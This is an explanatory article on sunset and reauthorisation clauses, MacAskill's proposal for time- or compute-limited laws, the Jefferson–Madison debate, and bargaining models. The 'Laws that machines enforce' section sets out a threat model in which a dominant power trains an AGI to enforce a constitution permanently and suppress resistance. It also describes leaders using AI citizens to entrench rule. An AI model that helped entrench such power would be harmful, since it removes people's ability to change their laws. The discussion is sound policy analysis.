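# Laws and institutions that expire unless renewed, by calendar date or by computation used

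## What a reauthorisation clause is, and the proposal to use it for AI

A reauthorisation clause ends a law or an institution at a set point unless the responsible body, usually a legislature, votes to keep it. Most laws instead stay in force until a majority votes to repeal them. Politicians and lawyers more often call it a sunset clause. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*, drafters include one when they feel that Parliament should have a chance to reassess a law's merits after a fixed period. Legislatures have attached such clauses to anti-terrorism powers and emergency health laws. Texas applies the idea to much of its government. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 state agencies and other bodies due for review over 12 years, most of them with an expiry date.

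In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that every major new law or institution should need reauthorisation, because advanced AI could otherwise make the decisions of the next few decades permanent. Each could expire after a set number of years or, more unusually, after computers had performed a set amount of computation.

### The five parts of the clause

The drafters of such a clause must decide how long the term runs, who reviews the law before the term ends, what kind of vote renews it, what the law will be if no renewal passes, and how long the next term lasts. Suppose, for example, that in 2027 a country creates an AI licensing agency and forbids companies to release the most powerful AI systems without a licence from it, and that the drafters copy Texas, which has put expiry dates on its agencies since 1977.

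Texas typically gives an agency 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*, so the imagined agency would expire in 2039. Instead of this calendar term, the drafters could have chosen a compute term, which ends once computers have performed a set amount of work, or an event trigger, which ends the agency's mandate when a defined event occurs.

The agency undergoes a formal evaluation, called a sunset review, before the vote. On the Texas timetable, the agency would publish a report on itself in September 2037. The reviewing commission, which in Texas consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, would then have until January 2039 to have its staff examine the agency, hold a public hearing and vote on recommendations. The staff start by asking whether the state still needs the agency. For agencies that license occupations, the Texas statute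 adds the questions of whether licensing is the least restrictive way to protect the public, and whether market forces, private certification or the enforcement of other laws could do the same job. These added questions would apply to AI with little change.

The renewal vote comes next, in the first half of 2039. In Texas, renewal requires an ordinary bill, which both chambers must pass and the governor may veto. Other systems make renewal easier. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) explains that in British anti-terrorism law, a minister typically lays an order before Parliament to continue the law. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the order, while under the negative procedure it becomes law after a set period unless one of the Houses objects. The negative procedure removes most of the clause's effect, because once the minister has laid the order,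 the law continues if Parliament does nothing, just as a permanent law would.

If no renewal passes in time, the law lapses, even if nobody intended it to. The legal position that then applies is called the reversion. In Texas, an abolished agency keeps its full powers for a year while it winds up its business, and its property and records then pass to another agency. The legislature can also move the agency's functions elsewhere. The drafters of the AI law would face a harder choice, because they have created both an agency and a prohibition on releasing new systems without a licence. If the two expire together, any company may release any system from the day the agency closes. If the prohibition is in a separate, permanent section, it survives the agency, and no company can lawfully release a new system because nobody remains to grant the licence. The drafters' choice therefore affects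 who would welcome a lapse, even though the expiry date is the same.

The last part is the length of the next term. A renewal bill in 2039 might give the agency another 12 years, or four if legislators have doubts. It might also drop the expiry date, which would make the agency permanent after a single use of the clause. Some drafters guard against this by writing repeated renewals into the original law. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 1* (2000), a record of a House of Commons committee debate, includes a proposed clause of this type. The act would have expired after five years unless a minister made an order continuing it for five more. The minister could make the order only after laying a draft before Parliament, with a review of the previous five years, and winning a vote in each House. The clause also dealt with successive five-year periods after that.

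### Devices that look similar

A review clause obliges someone to report on a law by a certain date, and the law continues whatever the report concludes. European Union legislation contains many of these. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review Clauses in EU Legislation* (2018) is a running checklist of them that includes provisions for review, evaluation and reporting. Texas uses both review and expiry. The same commission reviews all the bodies concerned, but river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution do not face abolition if the legislature fails to act. In everyday usage, "sunset clause" can mean either device. The University of Birmingham, for instance, counts a provision that only triggers a review as one kind of sunset clause, so readers can't tell from a news report that a bill "has a sunset clause" whether the resulting law can expire.

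A one-off temporary law also has an expiry date, but its makers expect it to end. The UK's Coronavirus Act of 2020 was mostly of this kind. Most of its provisions were to expire after two years, with a possible six-month extension, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*. Ireland's emergency health act of the same year had a true reauthorisation clause, under which the powers would lapse after 9 November 2020 unless both houses of parliament passed a resolution to continue them.

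The British act also required a vote every six months, as a compromise between some members of Parliament who did not want to grant the powers for two full years and a government that did not want to legislate again any sooner. The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal* calls this a "quasi-sunset". If the House of Commons had voted against renewal, the government would have had 21 days to end the temporary provisions that applied outside the devolved governments' powers. The powers continued unless a majority voted against them, so the arrangement was closer to a scheduled opportunity for repeal than to an expiry date.

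The third device is the power to repeal, which every ordinary legislature already has. The Texas legislature, for example, can abolish the commission by passing a bill in any session, but no deadline requires it to decide whether to keep the commission. If a legislature with only the power to repeal does nothing, the law stays in force and its defenders win, whereas under a reauthorisation clause the law expires and its opponents win.

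### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill taught moral philosophy at Oxford and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI (Forethought, *William MacAskill*). *Better Futures* is a series of essays about how to make the long-run future good if humanity survives. The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of the last essay, "How to Make the Future Better", under the heading "Explicitly temporary commitments". It appears alongside other ideas for keeping society's options open, including preventing autocracy, delaying decisions about space and slowing down AI progress.

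These ideas address the danger of lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes very hard or impossible to change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an earlier essay in the series, MacAskill admits that the word is awkward, since a regime might last forever simply because the people in charge never want to change it, although they could. He prefers a definition by the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain possible afterwards. The definition has no sharp threshold, and MacAskill treats lock-in as a matter of degree.

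MacAskill argues that laws could become locked in through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. A state could give such a system the job of enforcing a constitution or a treaty, and the system would not age, retire or change its mind. He therefore proposes that if commitments could soon bind indefinitely, their makers should say when they end. He also cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began under interim agreements.

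MacAskill describes the scope of the proposal in two different ways. In the section on the proposal, he applies it to "any new major laws or institutions", including domestic ones, but does not define "major". In the summary at the start of the essay, he proposes making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, which would cover a treaty but not a national licensing agency. He gives 20 years as an example of how long a law or institution could last before needing renewal, but does not argue for that number over ten or fifty.

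MacAskill's alternative to a calendar term is a compute term, under which a law would end after computers had performed a certain number of operations. Compute means computing work, or the hardware that does it. The work is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. MacAskill does not say how many operations the term would allow or whose computers would count.

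He calls this "subjective" time but does not explain the term. He most likely means time as a mind experiences it, as opposed to time on the clock. A mind that ran ten times faster than a human one would fit ten years of thinking into one calendar year. Computation is a rough measure of how much thinking machines have done. If AI systems come to do most of a society's research and planning, the total computation since a law passed gives some indication of how much that society has been through, even though the number of calendar years may give very little.

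An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it would probably pack a century of technological development into less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that rate, a law with a 20-year term would stay in force through two centuries' worth of new technology before a renewal vote. If the term were instead measured by computation used, the vote would come sooner as computers did more work.

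But the same paper gives a reason for doubt. The main concern it raises is that human thought and institutional timetables will not speed up along with technology, an effect it also compares to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A legislature in that position might have several compute terms expire within one session, with no more time than before to review the laws concerned.

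A plain count of FLOP also leaves out improvements in algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that these improvements were cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which adjusts the count for how much more each operation achieves. A law could set its term in either measure, but the same term would expire sooner in effective compute.

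MacAskill finds temporary commitments most compelling where nobody yet has the wisdom to know the right decision. He names two such areas without qualification, the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. The possibilities for AI rights range from people owning digital minds, as they own software today, to digital minds holding property and voting, in which case they would soon outnumber human voters. He says he has no good answer to what a flourishing society of humans and digital minds would look like. Nearly all the resources in space lie beyond the solar system, and as things stand, space resources may go to whoever seizes them first. For space, he also considers rules that take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching one per cent of the size of Earth's. Unlike an event trigger, which fixes when a rule ends, such a condition fixes when it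 begins.

The third area, which he suggests more tentatively, is the governance of any national or multilateral project to build AGI. Whoever runs a successful project might end up with powers close to those of a world government, so the project's founding rules could matter far more than the people who write them expect.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the full text of the essay, MacAskill warns that his ideas "aren't deeply vetted" and that he expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful on closer study. In a footnote, he calls the idea of reauthorisation clauses "not entirely robust", because interested parties might spend huge resources competing for influence when an agreement comes up for renewal.

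## Why laws should not be permanent: generations and AI enforcement

The case for expiry dates is much older than AI. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in Paris on 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He was then the American minister to France, and politicians in both countries were working on new constitutions. MacAskill quotes the letter's conclusion in support of reauthorisation clauses, but part of Jefferson's reasoning for it fails if lawmakers no longer die.

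### Jefferson's argument

Jefferson thought it self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it yields without using the property up. A life tenant, for example, may eat the fruit of an orchard but not fell the trees. Jefferson reasoned that when a landholder dies, the land goes back to society. A child or a creditor may then receive it, but only under laws that the society could have made differently. He concluded that nobody has a natural right to leave land burdened with debts that outlast them. Otherwise one man could spend several generations' income from the land during his own life.

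Jefferson then extended the argument from individuals to generations. He held that a society's rights cannot exceed the sum of its members' rights, so if no member can bind a successor, neither can all the members together. An heir may still have to pay a father's debts, because the society they both belong to can order it. But no such authority stands above two successive generations, which he compared to two independent nations.

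Jefferson worried mainly about debt. He imagined that two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equaled the entire income from French land, and asked whether the French would then have to give up their country to the Genoese. He thought they clearly would not. He wanted France's new constitution to void any public debt still unpaid after 19 years, partly because this would make wars harder for governments to finance.

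Jefferson extends the argument to laws in only a few lines. He argues that government deals with persons and property, and that the living are masters of both, so a constitution or law loses its force when the people who made it die. Enforcing it after that is, he writes, "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson was wrong to believe that nobody had raised the question before. The historian Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace for its time. The legal scholar Rubenfeld (1998), in *The Moment and the Millennium*, finds nearly the same thought in Adam Smith's lectures of the 1760s and in the writings of Noah Webster, Thomas Paine and the Marquis de Condorcet.

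### Where the 19 years came from

To find the length of the term, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one more year. Real generations overlap, so he needed a term that would be the same in every year. He chose the time it takes for most of the adults alive at the start of the term to die.

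Jefferson estimated the length of a generation from the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. If that many people were born each year and died at the ages in the table, the society would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19.

Jefferson's method gives a longer term today. As a rough illustration, if everyone lived to exactly 80 and adults were spread evenly over the ages from 21 to 80, half of them would be dead after 29 and a half years. MacAskill's example of a 20-year term resembles Jefferson's, but it would therefore need some other justification. Jefferson's method also counts only deaths, so a law gets as close to expiring in a quiet year as in one that transforms the economy.

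### Why a power of repeal was not enough

Jefferson argued that a law that expires leaves the next generation freer than a permanent law it can vote to repeal. He agreed that the power of repeal would be equivalent if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but said that no form of government allows this. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and every proposal has to pass various checks. Factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests corrupt them. He concluded that a law of limited duration is "much more manageable than one which needs ...".

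This is the most useful part of the letter for a modern drafter. It does not depend on who owns the earth or what authority the dead have, so it would apply even to a law passed last year.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of 4 February 1790, Madison called the idea "a great one" but doubted that it suited human affairs. He had done much to shape the American constitution and now sat in the first Congress. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature cannot revoke, and ordinary laws, and raised different objections for each.

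Madison objected to Jefferson's treatment of debt. He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. They also inherit improvements that the dead made, and they owe something in return. A country may also borrow to repel a conquest whose evils would have lasted for generations. Madison thought that the United States had perhaps incurred its own debt, most of it from the war of independence, principally for the benefit of posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such loans. He thought the burdens on the living should not exceed what earlier generations had advanced to them.

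That defeats the claim that no obligation can pass from one generation to the next. People who keep the benefits of a loan have a poor case for refusing to repay it. But Madison went further and said that people who benefit from improvements made by the dead can repay them only by carrying out their wishes. This is much harder to accept, because someone who inherits a bridge may owe money to those who paid for it without having to obey the builder's views on tolls. The legal scholar Ilan Wurman presents the constitution itself as one of these improvements in *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a video for the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The video also leaves open why benefiting from good institutions should oblige people to keep them unchanged.

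Madison's practical objections have lasted better. He warned that a constitution that must be actively renewed by a fixed date might leave the country in an interregnum, with no lawful government. Regular revision would also create factions that might otherwise never form, and the government would lose the respect that people give to old institutions. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would vanish unless the legislature renewed the laws in time. Those who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily for a distant return.

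He also used Jefferson's point about repeal against him, arguing that factions and bribery can block a renewal as easily as a repeal. The obstacles that make it hard to pass a law protect people from oppression as long as existing laws continue by default, but once every law needs a fresh vote to survive, the same obstacles could lead to anarchy.

This objection applies to every reauthorisation clause. If the imaginary AI licensing agency of 2027 lapsed because two chambers could not agree, nobody would have decided that the country was better off without it. But Madison was attacking a rule that made all laws expire, including the law of property. A clause in the agency's founding act would not affect land titles, and the drafters could make the lapse less abrupt with a winding-up period like the one in Texas. They could do less about the loss of confidence before the law expires. An investor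 planning a 30-year project will rely less on a law with two years left to run, however orderly its end would be.

Madison thought the only way to avoid these dangers was tacit assent, the doctrine that people accept existing laws unless they expressly dissent. He argued that majority rule itself depends on this doctrine. A majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement that everyone had to consent to at the start. If silence cannot count as consent, each person who comes of age must expressly accept majority rule before any majority can bind them.

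The inference from silence is weak, for reasons Jefferson had already given. People who have no practical way to change a law may stay quiet without accepting it. The point about majority rule is good, however. A renewal vote needs rules about who may vote and how many votes are enough, and those rules have to exist before the vote, so not everything can expire at once.

Madison granted that the idea could be useful in particular cases, and said he would be glad to see Congress adopt the principle to curb unjust or unnecessary burdens on later generations. This leaves room for expiry dates on some laws. Jefferson continued to hold his thesis, which Rubenfeld traces through Jefferson's second inaugural address in 1805 and letters of 1813 and 1816.

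### Reasons to bind the future on purpose

Later defenders of lasting constitutions have argued that such constitutions benefit later generations. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a government that rests on consent can also rest on a constitution that shuts out later consent. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarises the answer. People cannot act together until they settle on a way of making decisions. If that procedure is always open to revision, the losers of any vote can demand a different one, and no decision is ever final. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore help their successors to govern themselves.

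Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices in advance. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens but knew their song would lure him to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose objections Kis sets out, thinks constitutions fit this example poorly. Ulysses expected to lose his reason, but a later majority that disagrees with the founders may be sane. His crew followed exact instructions, while judges have to use their own judgment to interpret abstract principles. Waldron thinks a procedure for delaying decisions would deal with passing bouts of public hysteria.

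Kis accepts these differences but defends precommitment on another ground. Kis argues that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, so even people who expect to remain rational have a reason to bind themselves to a good one.

These arguments give little support to permanent laws on particular subjects. The need for a stable procedure may justify entrenching the rule that both chambers must approve a bill, but it gives no reason to entrench one generation's answer on AI rights. A reauthorisation clause fits Holmes's argument fairly well, because it is a rule about how people will decide. Ulysses's crew were also to untie him from the mast once they had passed the island, which amounts to an event trigger.

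Perez (2022), in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms*, gives a reason for longer commitments that is harder to reconcile with expiry dates. Climate change, asteroid impacts and AI safety all need sustained effort from successive governments. Each generation has an incentive to leave the burden to the next, and people will be less willing to make sacrifices now if they expect their successors to abandon the work. An expiry date on an AI safety law gives every later government a scheduled opportunity to abandon that work. A drafter who accepts Perez's reasoning might reserve short terms for rules whose content is in doubt, and give longer terms to rules that work only if everyone expects them to last.

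Jefferson's case and some of the replies to it assume that people can be truly committed only by their own act. Rothwell (2025), in a philosophy dissertation at York University in Toronto, finds this assumption on both sides of the debate about constitutions and calls it a mistake. If she is right, a later generation's lack of consent is not enough to justify expiry dates, and their defenders would also have to show that permanence does some harm.

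### Laws that machines enforce

In Jefferson and Madison's time, the people who enforced a law eventually died, as did those who made it. Even a law that nobody repealed could lose its force because judges read it differently, officials stopped applying it, or a revolution ended it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, MacAskill attributes much of this change to limits on rulers' power. They died, they could not fix the values of the next generation, and they could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims after them. He thinks AGI could remove all these limits. His account of how AGI might enforce a law condenses a longer argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

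MacAskill asks readers to imagine a world after AGI in which one country, company or alliance dominates all others and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could proceed in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, consult the AGI in doubtful cases and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
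3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that hold what the system has learned, in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the working systems have kept their goals as they learned new things.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Together the steps block the usual ways laws have decayed. The original copy prevents reinterpretation, machine police do not gradually stop enforcing a rule, and a rebellion would have to defeat those police.

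Madison's doctrine of tacit assent makes sense only where dissent could have some effect, so it loses most of its force once machines can suppress any resistance. AI enforcement also supplies the enforcers Waldron said constitutions lacked, ones that carry out their instructions exactly. That makes his point about disagreement matter more, because human judges who use their own judgment let some of the views of their own time into an old constitution, and an AGI that consults only the original copy would not.

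The scheme does not need a world power, since a single country could use it at home. But the result would last indefinitely only if that country came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. That would require much better methods for reading an AI system's goals from its weights. MacAskill thinks both sides might welcome some such treaties because they would avoid the waste of economic conflict or war, but he also thinks the treaties need not last forever.

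Constant change in the past does not rule out a stable future. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot. The analogy answers the objection that history has always been in flux and will probably stay that way, but it gives no estimate of how likely a stable end is. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky calls the discussion of lock-in one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century, and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could point only to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied the detailed argument, but nobody has built a system of this kind, and developers cannot yet give an AI a chosen goal and be sure that the AI will keep it.

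MacAskill says these events are likely enough to matter, though he is not confident they will happen. A modest chance of permanent enforcement may well justify expiry dates in the laws that AGI systems would enforce. It is a weaker reason for putting expiry dates in every major law, because the problems Madison described would arise even if AGI were never developed.

### If the lawmakers never die

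Jefferson's term ends when most of the adults alive at its start have died, so it would never end if they did not die. In a footnote to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill accepts that Jefferson's argument would not apply to an immortal generation. He thinks such a generation is a real possibility, because medicine might halt ageing and a digital mind could move from one computer to the next. His example is Stalin, who could have used such technology to live indefinitely and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

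MacAskill suspects that after a long enough time, we should treat a person's later self as somebody else. A woman of 900 would then be no more bound by a law she supported at 40 than by one her ancestors supported. He does not say how long is long enough, and the suggestion works best for people who change. Elsewhere he predicts that people will be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and that some may make themselves permanently loyal to a religion or party. After nine centuries, such a person might still agree with their younger self about everything that matters. It would be odd to call them a different person, but laws made by rulers like this are the ones that most need an end date.

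Another way to rescue Jefferson's rule is to apply his own arithmetic to a growing population. He assumed a constant population, in which the people who were adults when a law passed fall to half of all adults when half of them have died. In a growing population, they fall to half sooner. If nobody dies but the number of adults doubles in three years, the original adults are then half of the total, and they soon become a minority. Newcomers who had no say in the law outnumber them, which is close to what Jefferson objected to.

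A term that ends at that point would still work if people were immortal. It could also be very short if digital minds count as members of the society, because MacAskill expects them to multiply far faster than humans. The revised rule would not help, however, if a fixed group of immortals admitted no newcomers, or if the newcomers were all copies of Stalin.

### Protecting the clause itself

Suppose the constitution in MacAskill's scenario ends after 20 years unless the citizens vote to renew it. An AGI that enforces the constitution faithfully will also enforce this clause. Expiry might even become more dependable than it is now, when a government with a loyal army can ignore a deadline. The clause therefore offers good protection against rules becoming permanent by accident, which can happen when well-meaning founders write rules for a new institution in a hurry and never consider how long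 the machines will keep applying them.

The expiry date would have to be part of the AGI's goal, though, as well as the legal text. If engineers trained the system to enforce a list of rules and left out the expiry date, the robots would keep enforcing the constitution after it had legally expired. Each stored copy of the weights would need the same limit. The founders would also have to decide who commands the robots on the day after a lapse, or they would recreate the interregnum Madison feared, with an army that has no settled commander.

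A more familiar problem is that, unless something prevents it, a legislature can delete an expiry date by the same vote it uses to amend any other law. Founders could require a larger majority to remove the clause, or let a removal take effect only after the next election, which would apply Waldron's idea that delay is a remedy for short-lived panics. But this makes the clause one more attempt to bind later generations, and on Jefferson's principle it should expire with everything else. On Holmes's argument, though, the clause is easier to justify as a lasting rule than the laws it governs, because it fixes when people will decide and leaves the decision to them. Entrenchment may still fail in practice. Perez points out that it uses up scarce political capital and is not foolproof even when it succeeds.

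A government that controls the renewal vote can keep a law in force without removing its expiry clause. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. Renewal votes would hardly slow them down if they also decided who could vote or who counted the ballots. He also expects that a dictator after AGI could rule without coercion, because the regime could create AI citizens, and eventually human ones, who sincerely support it. The law would then be renewed every time even if the vote were free and the count honest, and better drafting cannot prevent that.

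The expiry clause therefore constrains a government only to the extent that people outside it can insist on the clause. MacAskill treats the prevention of autocracy as a separate task. Rival states may be able to protect such a clause better than a single dominant one. If two countries enforce a treaty through their own machines, and each can verify the other's, neither can delete the expiry date alone. Either can also end the treaty by refusing to renew it. This would not protect their citizens if both governments agreed to keep renewing the treaty against the citizens' wishes.

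## How an expiry date changes political bargaining

Madison doubted that all laws should expire, but he had already won an expiry date for the Impost Act, which raised revenue from import duties. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes the debate in the first Congress. Some members thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the duties. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal.

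Gerry's answer applies to every reauthorisation clause. Any body with a veto can preserve a permanent law by blocking its repeal, but it can end an expiring law by blocking its renewal. Gersen thinks this difference is very important because it is so hard to pass anything through a legislature.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the strictness of a country's AI licensing law is measured on a scale from 0 (no law) to 10 (a ban on all new systems). The current law is at 6. The House prefers 4 and the Senate prefers 8, and each chamber judges a law only by its distance from that preference. The president signs whatever both chambers pass.

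If the law is permanent, it stays at 6 no matter who writes the bill, because the Senate rejects any move below 6 and the House rejects any move above it.

Now suppose that the law expires and the reversion is 0. Each chamber compares a renewal bill with 0 instead of 6. The House will accept anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as 0 is, and the Senate will accept anything above 0. Suppose also that one chamber drafts the bill and the other can only accept or reject it. If the House drafts, it proposes 4 and the Senate accepts. If the Senate drafts, it proposes 8 and the House accepts, assuming that a chamber with nothing to gain or lose votes to renew. Either way, the drafter gets the law it wants, and the other chamber is worse off than it was at 6.

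Then a new president who prefers 1 takes office, with a veto that Congress cannot override. This president would rather have no law than anything stricter than 2. Both chambers prefer 2 to no law, so they can renew the law at 2 but no stricter. If the law had been permanent, the president could not have moved it from 6, because the Senate would have blocked every cut.

These results depend heavily on the reversion. The table shows the outcome under four reversions for the earlier case of two chambers and an agreeable president.

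| Reversion | Renewals both chambers accept | Outcome if the House drafts | Outcome if the Senate drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 | 8 |

With a reversion of 5, the chambers are deadlocked again. The House will not go above 5 and the Senate will not go below it, so the law lapses and policy returns to 5, even though both chambers want an AI law. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh 2015) reaches the same conclusion in a model of the US Congress. Renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that returns when the temporary law expires, not on the temporary law itself. In the example, the renewal vote is the same whether the expiring law stood at 6 or at 7.

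### The drafter and whoever can live with a lapse

An expiry date therefore gives power to whoever drafts the renewal and to whoever minds a lapse least. With a reversion of 0, a lapse leaves the new president one step from their preferred point and the Senate eight steps from its own, so the president can credibly refuse to sign and the Senate has to settle for very little.

If the agency expires but the ban on unlicensed systems survives, the reversion is instead 10, a complete ban. That is only two steps from the Senate's preferred point, so the Senate will accept nothing below 6, while the president who prefers 1 would sign almost anything. Drafters who choose what survives a lapse therefore also choose who will have the stronger bargaining position at renewal, perhaps many years later.

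The outcome also depends on whether legislators can amend the law when it comes up for renewal. Suppose they can only continue it unchanged or let it lapse. With a reversion of 0, both chambers would continue the law at 6, and nobody could use the deadline to rewrite it. But the president who prefers 1 would reject a law at 6, so it would lapse, even though everyone would have accepted a law at 2. A vote without amendments protects the original bargain while preferences stay roughly the same, but makes a lapse more likely once they change.

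In real bargaining, legislators can make counteroffers, and they may misjudge one another or carry out a threat that hurts them so that they are believed next time. A law can then lapse even when everyone with a veto would have preferred some form of renewal. But if nobody believes the law could lapse, the deadline gives nobody leverage. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study of American states, finds that the laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice instead of a habit.

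Gersen adds that expiry dates shift power between institutions. An agency that needs a new law to survive has more reason to follow the legislature's wishes, so legislators gain power over officials. Expiry dates also let today's legislators put an item on their successors' agenda, though the successors may then change the law's substance. This is risky for a majority that expects to lose power, since the people voting on renewal will probably want something different.

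### When today's law becomes tomorrow's default

The worked example takes the original law as given. But legislators voting on a permanent law know it will be the default in later bargaining, and this can stop them from agreeing even when they want the same thing.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016) model this problem in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, and their 2010 working paper with the same title sets out the model in detail. Two players repeatedly choose between two policies. Before each round, the strength of each player's preference for one policy over the other is drawn at random. Both must agree to a change, and whatever they choose becomes the default for the next round. The players look ahead, but give future rounds somewhat less weight.

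In the last round, each player votes for the policy they prefer that day. In the round before, they also consider the default they will leave behind. That default matters only if they disagree in the last round, so each player thinks about which policy they would want in those cases. A player who would usually want the looser policy when the two disagree will vote for the stricter one now only if the immediate gain outweighs the risk of being stuck with it. In the model, this bias is called partisanship. It depends on how a player's preferences conflict with the other player's, so two people with very similar views can behave like bitter opponents.

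Patience makes the problem worse, because a patient player cares more about future defaults. In one of the working paper's examples, the players' preferences agree 64 per cent of the time, yet bargaining approaches complete gridlock as they become very patient. With more than two players, the result depends on how many votes a change needs. Under simple majority rule, the middle voter decides every round and the bias disappears. Requiring a larger majority directly makes change harder and also makes the decisive voters more partisan. Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, find that this polarisation also increases when the policy environment is more volatile. AI policy is volatile, so a permanent AI law that needs broad agreement would be especially exposed to this polarisation.

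An automatic expiry date removes the bias in this model. If the policy always returns to the same default, today's vote doesn't affect later bargaining positions, so the players can vote for what they want now. The working paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, total welfare over a long period is higher with expiring laws than with permanent ones.

The proof shows only that at least one of the two policies would work as the fixed default, and legislators might disagree about which one. The result can also fail when one side sometimes cares far more than the other. A player who wants a particular default badly enough may then give way on today's policy, which can help the side with more at stake. More importantly for a drafter, the model has only two policies, which Dziuda and Loeper chose partly to leave out the power to make proposals. In the worked example, that power lets one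 chamber rewrite the law at the other's expense. The model therefore gives a good reason to think that expiry dates can prevent gridlock, but it does not show whether the gain is worth the extra power for whoever makes the proposals.

### Expiry as a way to win votes

The same reasoning explains why an expiry date can help a law pass. Suppose an AI accident makes both chambers want a strict rule this year. The House values the rule at 1 and the Senate at 3. The danger has an even chance of being over by next year. If the danger remains, both chambers will value the rule as they do now. If it is over, the House will value the rule at −4, but the Senate will still want it and refuse to repeal it.

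A permanent rule gives the House a benefit of 1 this year. Next year the House is equally likely to gain another 1, if the danger persists, or lose 4, if it passes, for an average loss of 1.5. The average total is minus 0.5, so the House votes against the rule even though it wants it today. If the rule expires after a year, the House gains 1 now and will renew the rule only if the danger persists, for an average total of 1.5. The House then votes yes, and the Senate gets a rule it would not otherwise have had.

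But the Senate will offer an expiry date only if it has to. If the House would lose 2 instead of 4 from an outdated rule, the permanent rule would be worth 0.5 to the House on average. The House would still prefer the expiring version, but it would vote for either, so the Senate can insist on the permanent one. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, too, legislators who are free to choose will use expiry dates to win votes they need, and will often leave them out where they would have done some good.

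MacAskill's proposal would remove this choice for major laws. Opponents would no longer have to fear being stuck with such a law forever, so more might pass. But supporters could no longer make a law permanent, even if they had the votes, or offer an expiry date as a concession.

There is some evidence that expiry dates win votes. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the 110th US Congress (2007–2008). Simply comparing bills with and without expiry dates would be misleading, because sponsors may add a date when a bill is in trouble. They therefore used the legislator's number of children, which might influence the use of expiry dates without otherwise affecting whether the bill passes. They estimate that including an expiry date raises the chance of passage by 60 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent for the bills that actually had one.

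These numbers may be biased because legislators with large families may also differ in age, religion or the kinds of bills they sponsor, any of which could directly affect a bill's chances. The numbers also come from only one Congress. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size because it agrees with the theory and with the common view among legal scholars that temporary laws are easier to pass.

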